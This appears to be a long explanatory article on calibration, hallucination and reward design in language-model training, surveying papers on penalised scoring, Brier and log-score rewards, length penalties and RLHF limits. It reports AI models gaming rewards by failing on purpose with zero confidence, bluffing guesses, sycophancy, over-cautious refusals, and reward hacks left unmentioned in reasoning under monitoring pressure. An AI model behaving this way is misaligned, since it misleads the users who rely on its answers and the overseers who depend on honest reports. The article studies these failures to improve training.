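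*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated for confidence from 0 to 100. A plain statement about where two people first met got ratings from 70 to 85, and a sentence beginning "I'm positive that" got 85 to 95. These are only two sentences on different subjects, but they suggest that readers hear less confidence in plain wording than in emphatic wording. Plain wording still implies a lot of confidence, so stating a guess plainly is misleading too.

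Hedges are most useful when they appear on wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of an AI partner's mistaken turns when it didn't hedge. When the researchers added hedges to only those turns, acceptance fell to 34%, with no significant drop for correct turns. A real chatbot has to decide for itself when to hedge. When the hedges came from the AI's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones, and people became no better at telling wrong turns from correct ones.

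## Accuracy scores that reward guessing

When a program checks answers against known solutions, raters' preference for a confident tone no longer matters, but training can still teach a model to bluff. An accuracy score usually gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If two models know the same facts, the one that guesses when unsure will therefore score higher than the one that abstains.

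*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of marking is a large part of why chatbots still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact. Nature published a version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

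### Why pretraining produces some errors

A pretrained model imitates its training text. After training on enough text, it rarely misspells words because spelling mostly follows rules, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Knowing a million birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. If the text never gave that person's birthday, a model that imitates the text well spreads its probability over all the dates, nearly all of which are wrong.

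Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Half the statements to be sorted come from the training text, which the proof assumes is free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The paper proves that

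$$\text{share of errors the model writes} \ \ge\ 2 \times \text{share it sorts wrongly} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta,$$

where $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays both subtracted terms are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ low. So a model that sorts 10% of birthday claims wrongly will get close to 20% of birthdays wrong when it writes them.

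By the same reasoning, a rule of thumb is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how many never appear at all.

Even so, hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished chatbot. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, although it would imitate the training text very badly. Later training could teach a model to abstain when asked for a birthday it hasn't learned, so we need to explain why that training often fails to do this.

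### Why guessing beats abstaining

Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average, and an abstention scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever $p$ is above zero, even if it is only the 1 in 365 chance of guessing someone's birthday. Kalai and colleagues rightly call the proof trivial. How much this incentive to guess matters depends on how common such marking is.

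"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveys ten popular benchmarks, including tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Nine mark each answer (or each requirement) right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. An "I don't know" can earn some credit on it, but possibly less than a passable answer that contains made-up facts. Three of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these graders sometimes give points to wrong guesses.

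OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The last column follows from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

The older o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy but made nearly three times as many errors. If the two models know roughly the same facts, o4-mini's 51 extra answers per hundred questions added 2 right answers and 49 wrong ones. It would score higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a twenty-fifth of the credit for a right one.

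The comparison shows what accuracy leaves out, but it doesn't show that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess. The two models differ in age and training, and OpenAI picked the example. The company acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but claims that scoreboards pressure developers to build models that guess. That seems plausible, though the pressure can't be overwhelming, since OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy. The incentive is more direct when the accuracy score is the training reward, as it is for most reasoning models.

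Web search helps a model find more of the answers, but when it doesn't find one, right-or-wrong marking still favours a guess.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The obvious remedy is to take points off for errors. Suppose the developer wants the model to answer only when it is more than $t$ confident. Kalai and colleagues propose 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

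$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above $t$.

| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t=0$) | Penalty 1 ($t=0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t=0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at $t = 0.75$ as 2.) With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −51. Both would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

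Exams for people, including older versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties, as did earlier hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking partly depends on its size, since a low penalty favors models that guess often and a high one favors models that guess rarely. With an open rubric, a single model can be best at every threshold, because it can adjust how often it guesses to suit the stated penalty.

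"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to the benchmarks developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench, in which models fix real software. A few separate hallucination tests would have little influence if the main benchmarks kept rewarding guesses.

But the right penalty depends on the use. A wrong release date for a film does almost no harm, while a wrong dose of a drug could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They argue that the thresholds can be fairly arbitrary, or even random, as long as the question states them. This works for a test, but people who ask a chatbot something almost never state a threshold, so the developer still has to choose a default. The scheme also penalizes an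 answer that is off by a day as much as one that is off by a century.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can avoid choosing a threshold by having the model state its confidence $q$ with each answer, and rewarding it for being accurate about that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. Their reward is

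$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one with 90% confidence loses 0.81, and a wrong one with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero when the model reports its true chance of being right, so honest reporting earns the highest expected score, $p^2$. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Scoring rules for which honesty is optimal are called proper, and the Brier score is one of several.

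Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six unrelated sets. Calibration error is in percentage points.

| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
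|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained only) | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

A model with 63% accuracy would get an error of 37 points by claiming total confidence in every answer. The confidence of the model trained on correctness alone was also no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The pretrained model's confidence had been hardly any better at this, so training didn't destroy useful information, but it raised accuracy without making the confidence useful.

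Adding the Brier term almost removed the error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other tests, the error was still large, at 21 points. A separate classifier that predicted when the correctness-trained model would be wrong came fairly close, with errors of 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 elsewhere, but it requires running a second model.

### When failing on purpose pays

A model can easily achieve perfect calibration by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Whether this increases its reward depends on exactly how the reward is calculated.

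Replace the Brier term with another proper rule, the log score, which adds $\ln q$ for a right answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. An honest attempt now has an expected reward of

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is $0.5 - 0.69$, or about −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 for correctness and $\ln 1 = 0$ for calibration, so the model scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Under the Brier reward, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence also earns 0, but an honest attempt earns $p^2$, which is never negative.

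Damani and colleagues had already proved that the log score doesn't reward correctness. In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues found models exploiting this in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some sources missing, and broke down its accuracy by question difficulty.

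| Reward | Failing on purpose pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | $p = 0.5$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log score | $p \approx 0.65$ | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Both unsafe rewards caused the largest relative drop in accuracy on the hard questions, where an honest attempt is least likely to succeed. Late in training the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would look good to a developer who tracked only calibration. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking.

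The damage varied widely. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero under both unsafe rewards. On another, doubling the Brier term did little harm, and the log score cut accuracy on hard problems only from 32% to 27%, although in theory the model should have given up on most of them. So the theory identifies which rewards a model can exploit, but it doesn't predict whether the model will learn to exploit them during training.

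A safe reward must be proper, and it must never give a right answer at near-zero confidence less than a wrong one. The single Brier reward only just meets the second condition, because both answers get 0. Rewards that use the double Brier term or the log score fail it, because a right answer at zero confidence gets −1 with the first and minus infinity with the second.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to Kalai's penalties. Reporting 70% confidence is like agreeing to answer at every threshold below 70% and abstain at every threshold above it. If one averages the penalised score over all thresholds, giving threshold $t$ a weight of $2(1-t)$, a right answer with confidence $c$ earns

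$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2.$$

These are the rewards Damani and colleagues used. Other weights give other safe rewards, some of which punish overconfidence more than underconfidence. The trained models mostly leaned in the direction the theory predicts. Developers who prefer the log score can still use it if they reduce its weight. With the log score at about a fifth of its usual weight, accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone.

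### Training a model to follow the threshold

When a model states its confidence, someone else must still decide whether the answer is good enough to use. It would be simpler if the user could set a confidence threshold in the prompt and the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below it. An earlier team tried to train a model to do this by drawing thresholds $t$ at random and applying a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for wrong answers, but the model hallucinated about as often whatever the threshold was.

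He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to the training algorithm, GRPO. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight responses are wrong and four abstain. Abstaining earns 0, while a wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 0.5 and −9 at a threshold of 0.9. After the subtraction and division, the rewards become −1 for wrong answers and +1 for abstentions in both cases, so the harsher penalty has no effect on the update. Most groups of responses contained only one or two different rewards, so the threshold rarely affected training.

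He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they multiplied all the rewards for a given threshold by $(1-t)^b$, with $b$ rising from 0 to 1 during training. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

The model did then respond to the threshold. Across eight benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. On competition mathematics, raising the target removed wrong answers much faster than right ones.

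It worked far less well for obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, the model answered only about 5% of the questions correctly when it had to try them all. Its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the target by 38 points on average, compared with 39 after ordinary training. It did answer fewer questions, which halved its losses under the penalised score. He and colleagues suggest that when a model lacks a fact, its confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, even though this is when users most need it to say it doesn't know.

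### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The best current models abstain much more reliably than these small ones. *All evaluations*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, includes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Versions of Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so a model with 50% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would answer 2% of all questions wrongly.

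LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, comes next at 8%. Its low rate supports OpenAI's 2025 point that a model doesn't need to know much to recognise its limits. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough. But a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate means little without the accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is Kalai's scheme with a threshold of 50%.

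Many models still guess when they don't know the answer. *Jais 3* (November 2026) compares a family of Arabic-centred models with others on SimpleQA-Verified. Most of the open models and two of the three frontier models guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer correctly, while the Jais models mostly abstained. The developers were testing their own product, but such a wide gap between models suggests that guessing depends largely on training.

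More capable models don't seem to guess less. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers nobody could know. Depending on the model, they committed to an answer anyway between 0% and 100% of the time, with no clear relation to capability. Adding a single instruction brought their actions back in line with their own judgement of what they knew.

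### Abstaining too much

Penalties can also make a model too cautious. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, some of which had no valid option. When ChatGPT Astra answered, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 26% to 38% for the others, but it abstained on 63% of the questions that had a valid answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on only about 1% of all questions and was right 29% of the time when it answered. Which of them is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and a user who can easily check the answer might reasonably prefer the model that answers more often.

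*PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about concepts that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B made something up 7.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for Gemma 3. But models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their good record came from a general reluctance to answer. Models wrongly treated an invented concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, so in many cases a model that could have recognised the concept as fake defined it anyway.

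## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A reward model can favour length, agreement and confidence at once, but developers usually correct one of these biases at a time. The simplest correction for length subtracts a little reward for every token. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a model with such a penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also became more confident and got fewer facts right. They call this reward bias substitution, because correcting one bias moves the optimisation pressure onto another.

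### The experiment

The researchers started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta with 3 billion parameters, and trained it with GRPO. The reward was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model minus a penalty for length:

$$r = r_{\text{model}} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}.$$

The experiment set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, so at the strongest setting each extra token lowered the score by 0.08 points. Each setting had four 600-step training runs with different random seeds.

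To measure confidence, the researchers asked each trained model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state how likely each answer was to be right. Another language model compared the answers with the dataset's reference answers. The researchers also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To measure sycophancy, they used Sharma and colleagues' test, which challenges a chatbot's answers, and counted how many right answers became wrong.

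| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Calibration error, in points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Right answers lost when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The runs without a penalty used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and they barely changed confidence, accuracy or calibration. So ordinary RLHF didn't cause the damage here. But the damage may not be specific to length, because another large term in the reward might also have hurt accuracy, and the researchers didn't try one.

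The model became more overconfident, mostly because it made more mistakes. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that increase, and higher confidence for only 4. Confidence also became less informative. The chance that a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, and a developer couldn't fix that by scaling down all the stated confidences.

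The steady MMLU score suggests that the model hadn't become less capable in general, so it is unclear why it did so much worse on TriviaQA. Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the penalised model refused to answer more often, and refusals would be marked wrong. But a model that refused more would probably state lower confidence, and this one stated higher confidence.

The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 41% figure runs from 29% to 52%. At $\lambda = 4$, neither the drop in accuracy nor the rise in confidence was clearly significant. That milder penalty roughly undid the growth from RLHF, bringing the average length to 188 tokens, close to the original 192. The experiment found clear harm only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

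Sycophancy did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the model already gave in so often that the rate had little room to rise, but a rate of around 60% seems to leave plenty of room.

They had some reason to expect a change. In a separate analysis, they looked at 14,375 answers that eight models gave to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. The training experiment doesn't test this, because it measured whether a model drops a correct fact, not whether it approves of bad behaviour.

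These results come from one small model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so a commercial chatbot might respond differently to the same penalty.

### How removing one bias exposes another

A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" uses about a dozen tokens, which incurs a penalty of almost a full point at $\lambda = 8$. Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models give lower scores to such hedges, so with the length penalty, dropping them raises the policy's reward in two ways. Models also tend to write more when they are unsure, according to a 2025 study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, so a length penalty may penalize uncertain answers most.

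Even a perfect correction for length can make a reward worse. Suppose a reward model adds 0.02 points per token and 0.7 points for sounding sure. A chatbot doesn't have the answer to a question and can either hedge or guess.

| | Quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Original score | Score without length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged answer, 60 tokens | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
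| Confident guess, 40 tokens | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The original reward correctly ranks the hedged answer first because the length bonus partly offsets the reward's bias towards confidence. After the developer removes the length bonus, the existing bias makes the confident guess rank first.

This explanation fits the experiment, but the researchers didn't test it directly. They could have checked whether, among answers of the same length, the reward model's scores depended more on stated confidence when the answers came from the penalised model. An independent audit they cite found that the same reward model gave higher scores to answers with invented supporting details and made-up quotations from named officials, even at equal length. The audit didn't examine confidence.

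Penalising one flaw can also push a model towards another. In 2025 Yuchun Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. GPT-4's ratings of the answers still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. They didn't measure whether the unpenalised models refused less, so the result only suggests that the penalty contributed to the refusals. In a related case, a small training run at Google put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, and the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention there rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

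### Why a fixed set of test answers can miss the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by checking that its scores no longer rise with length. But training produces new responses, and the correction may work differently on those.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction's effects by comparing a model trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality changed and whether the model shifted on any other feature irrelevant to quality.

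| | No other irrelevant feature shifts | Another irrelevant feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Quality stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify the run with $\lambda = 8$ as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of quality. If confidence had stayed the same instead of rising four points, the result would have counted as overcorrection.

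The paper proves that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even with perfect labels for the true quality of every response.

The proof uses a reward that adds up three features, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters. In the fixed test set, the three features are unrelated, and the correction removes length exactly. A developer then applies the same corrected reward to four different starting models. In each model's own responses the features follow bell curves with a variance of one, but they are correlated in different ways. With the usual KL penalty, removing the length term changes the average of any other feature by

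$$-\frac{\text{its correlation with length}}{\beta}.$$

Here are the results for $\beta = 1$. The signs for confidence are the reverse of the paper's, so that confidence rises as it did in the experiment.

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
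| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so any test on that set must give the same result for each. The outcomes differ because the starting models write differently. Removing the length bonus improves a model whose longer answers are mostly padding, but worsens one whose longer answers are better.

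A developer can tell the outcomes apart by training the model and measuring its new responses. The paper proves that they can always identify the outcome if they measure true quality and the other irrelevant features, with and without the correction. In practice this takes fresh human judgements or, as in this experiment, questions with known answers.

Tests on fixed responses are still useful, even though the proof shows that they can fail. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of noise. The models' accuracy on a standard benchmark correlated at 0.75 with their performance in best-of-n and at 0.61 with their performance in reinforcement learning. So a developer can use such a test to screen out poor reward models, but not to establish that a correction worked.

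Tests that only check rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still ranks all responses in the same order, but training behaves as if the developer had doubled $\beta$, and the policy stays closer to its starting point.

### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success.

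In five of the surveyed works, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of them the evidence comes from the survey team's own tests. Twelve others measured the quality of responses after optimisation and found an improvement, but didn't report enough about other biases to rule out a side effect. The remaining 13 didn't measure response quality after optimisation. No work in the survey checked whether the trained model had become more confident. Many of these corrections may well have succeeded, since the lack of evidence doesn't show that they failed.

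The team ran its own tests of two corrections for length. One, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, fits a curve to reward scores against length and subtracts it. The other, by Fein and colleagues, removes a direction from the reward model's internal activations. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked the best answer with and without the corrections.

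On the AlpacaEval prompts, Huang's correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled all the answers. But best-of-n chooses only between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five reward models switched from giving higher scores to longer answers to giving higher scores to shorter ones.

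Huang's correction had mostly small effects on quality. In length-controlled comparisons, answers picked with it beat those picked without it 48.2% to 51.2% of the time, depending on the reward model. The answers picked with it did significantly worse for two reward models and significantly better for two others. On school mathematics, the correction lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in these tests, so they can't say whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

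Fein and colleagues' method did better, winning 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with four of the reward models but only 46.2% with the fifth. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were partly testing their own method.

Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to try a correction on at least two different starting models and to measure length, confidence and sycophancy each time. If quality falls, they should also try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the original correction was too strong. If none does, length probably carried real information about quality, and the developer needs a different correction. A good result covers only the biases the developer measured, and the optimization pressure may have shifted to another feature, such as formatting or politeness.

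## Does human-preference feedback solve the problem?

A developer who corrects one bias at a time may never finish, because the optimisation pressure can move to a feature that nobody is measuring. Replacing the crude measures with detailed human judgement could penalise padding, flattery and bluffing together.

1. Simple metrics leave out most of what people value in an answer.
2. People can recognise a good answer even when they can't write down what makes it good.
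3. Detailed human judgement is therefore a better training target than a simple metric.

The first premise has good support. ROUGE doesn't measure whether a summary is true, and a citation count doesn't measure whether a legal argument works. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) argues that even a good benchmark hides too much in a single score, and that developers should report results by task type so that each organisation can reweight them for its own work. But "most" is too strong for some tasks. With good references, BLEU matched the preferences of Chatbot Arena users nearly as often as a large reward model did, because answers that share many phrases with a good reference tend to be good in other ways too.

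The second premise holds for qualities that a reader can see on the page. Readers could tell that the gymnastics summary was bad without a definition of a good one. The premise is much weaker for factual accuracy. Hosking's crowdworkers could use Google, but they still found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which actually contained the most errors.

For some tasks, human judgement is a better training target than an automatic metric. Stiennon and colleagues' best-of-n test supports this for summaries, where their learned reward picked better summaries than ROUGE did and its picks kept improving for longer as the number of candidates grew. But a policy trains on a model of human judgement, fitted to a record of which answers people clicked. Many of the objections concern what is lost in recording those choices and fitting the model.

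### What Casper and colleagues thought RLHF could not fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is the standard list of objections. It separates problems that developers could solve within RLHF, such as careless raters, from fundamental ones that require another method or safeguard. It lists several fundamental problems: people can't judge answers to hard questions well, a model can mislead them, and one reward function can't represent a diverse society. It also lists reward hacking and the possibility that a policy behaves badly in new situations even if every reward in training was correct.

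Researchers have made progress on several of these since 2023, though mostly by adding something to preference comparisons.

### Answers that raters can't check

A rater with ten minutes can't verify a long proof or a large program, so they will choose based on something else, such as tone. Although the training in Wen and colleagues' study is disputed, its evaluators missed many errors under a time limit.

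One approach is to help raters find errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique code, using programs in which people had deliberately inserted bugs. For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than the model alone.

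Giving raters a critique of an answer lets them judge harder work, but they must then judge the critique too, and a convincing false critique can mislead them just as a convincing false answer can. Critiques should help most when they point to something the rater can test, such as an input that makes a program crash.

Raters' preference for agreement needs a different remedy, because a rater who can check a claim may still enjoy being agreed with. Developers can have someone other than the user judge the answer, or use the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. Neither helps much when a user describes a quarrel with a friend, because the judge hears only the user's side.

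### Biases that raters share

Averaging over many raters removes errors that point in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe an error that averaging might not remove. Raters often work for the same contractors under the same pressures, and some may label distressing material. If strain changes what a person likes in an answer, it could shift many raters' choices in the same direction.

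They write $p_s$ for the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers one response to another. The reward model never sees the states, so it fits the average over them:

$$\bar{p}(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[p_s(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\big].$$

Suppose rested raters choose measured advice over instant comfort 60% of the time, and strained raters choose it 30% of the time. If half the comparisons come from strained raters, measured advice wins 45% of the time, and the reward model learns to score comfort higher. Collecting a million more comparisons under the same conditions would only make the 45% estimate more precise.

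Shared conditions can also make raters' errors correlated, so a large dataset contains less information than it seems to. If every pair among 10,000 labels has a correlation of 0.01, their average is only about as precise as that of 99 independent labels. Checking how often raters agree wouldn't reveal this, since raters in the same state tend to agree.

This is only a hypothesis so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for testing them, but no evidence that the bias exists. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers, and that datasets rarely record a rater's workload or breaks. A company that employs raters could test for the bias by giving the same comparisons to raters who had recently worked on distressing material and to raters who hadn't. If their choices differed, better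 working conditions would be an obvious remedy.

### Disagreement and the single score

People can also want different things without anyone being wrong. Suppose 60% of raters want a brief answer and 40% want a detailed one. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of 0.41 points. A policy that starts out evenly split and trains to the optimum with $\beta = 0.2$ then gives the brief answer 88% of the time, even though 40% of raters want the detailed one. The reward gap would be the same if every rater leaned slightly towards brevity, so we can't tell from the gap whether raters disagree or share a weak preference.

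Researchers have tried keeping the disagreement in the data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk mention jury learning, which retains dissenting views rather than reducing them to a majority label, and a study in which models that preserved individual raters' perspectives could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. This is a decent technical answer to the problem of using a single score, but it leaves open whose views should count. That question is hard to avoid when datasets align disproportionately with Western, college-educated and younger people, as another study they cite found.

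Predicting what each user wants would let developers avoid choosing between groups, but it makes flattery easier. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, every model became more sycophantic when given a user profile. Sometimes, too, one rater disagrees with the rest because they have spotted a mistake. The developer should then follow the minority, but no rule for combining preferences will do that by itself.

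### What richer feedback looks like

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. If an answer about a child's rash gives good advice on creams and then recommends a dangerous dose, a rater can only reject the whole answer, and the reward model can learn what was wrong only from many other comparisons. Casper and colleagues saw a trade-off, because feedback that carries more information is harder to collect and use. Researchers have tried at least four ways to get more information from feedback.

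**Marked passages.** In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators mark the faulty parts of long answers. They distinguished irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unsupported statements, and missing information. Each of these got its own reward model, and the total reward was

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \sum_j R_k(x,y,j),$$

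where $R_k$ scores segment $j$ of the answer on quality $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight on that quality. The policy received each part of the reward at the end of the segment that earned it, so training didn't have to guess which sentence had caused a low total. In human evaluation, the resulting model made fewer errors of every type than one trained on preference comparisons, though both were small.

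The relevance reward favoured short answers and the completeness reward favoured long ones, so the researchers could adjust length by changing a reward's weight. In ordinary RLHF, that trade-off depends on the raters' habits rather than a deliberate choice.

A person can also give feedback by explaining in writing what is wrong. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had a model write several revisions of a summary in response to a person's comments, kept the revision most similar to the comments, and fine-tuned the model on those revisions. With only 100 pieces of written feedback, a version of GPT-3 reached roughly human-level summarisation. But the method depends on the model understanding the comment and on the person having noticed the right fault, since a comment about style won't correct a false date.

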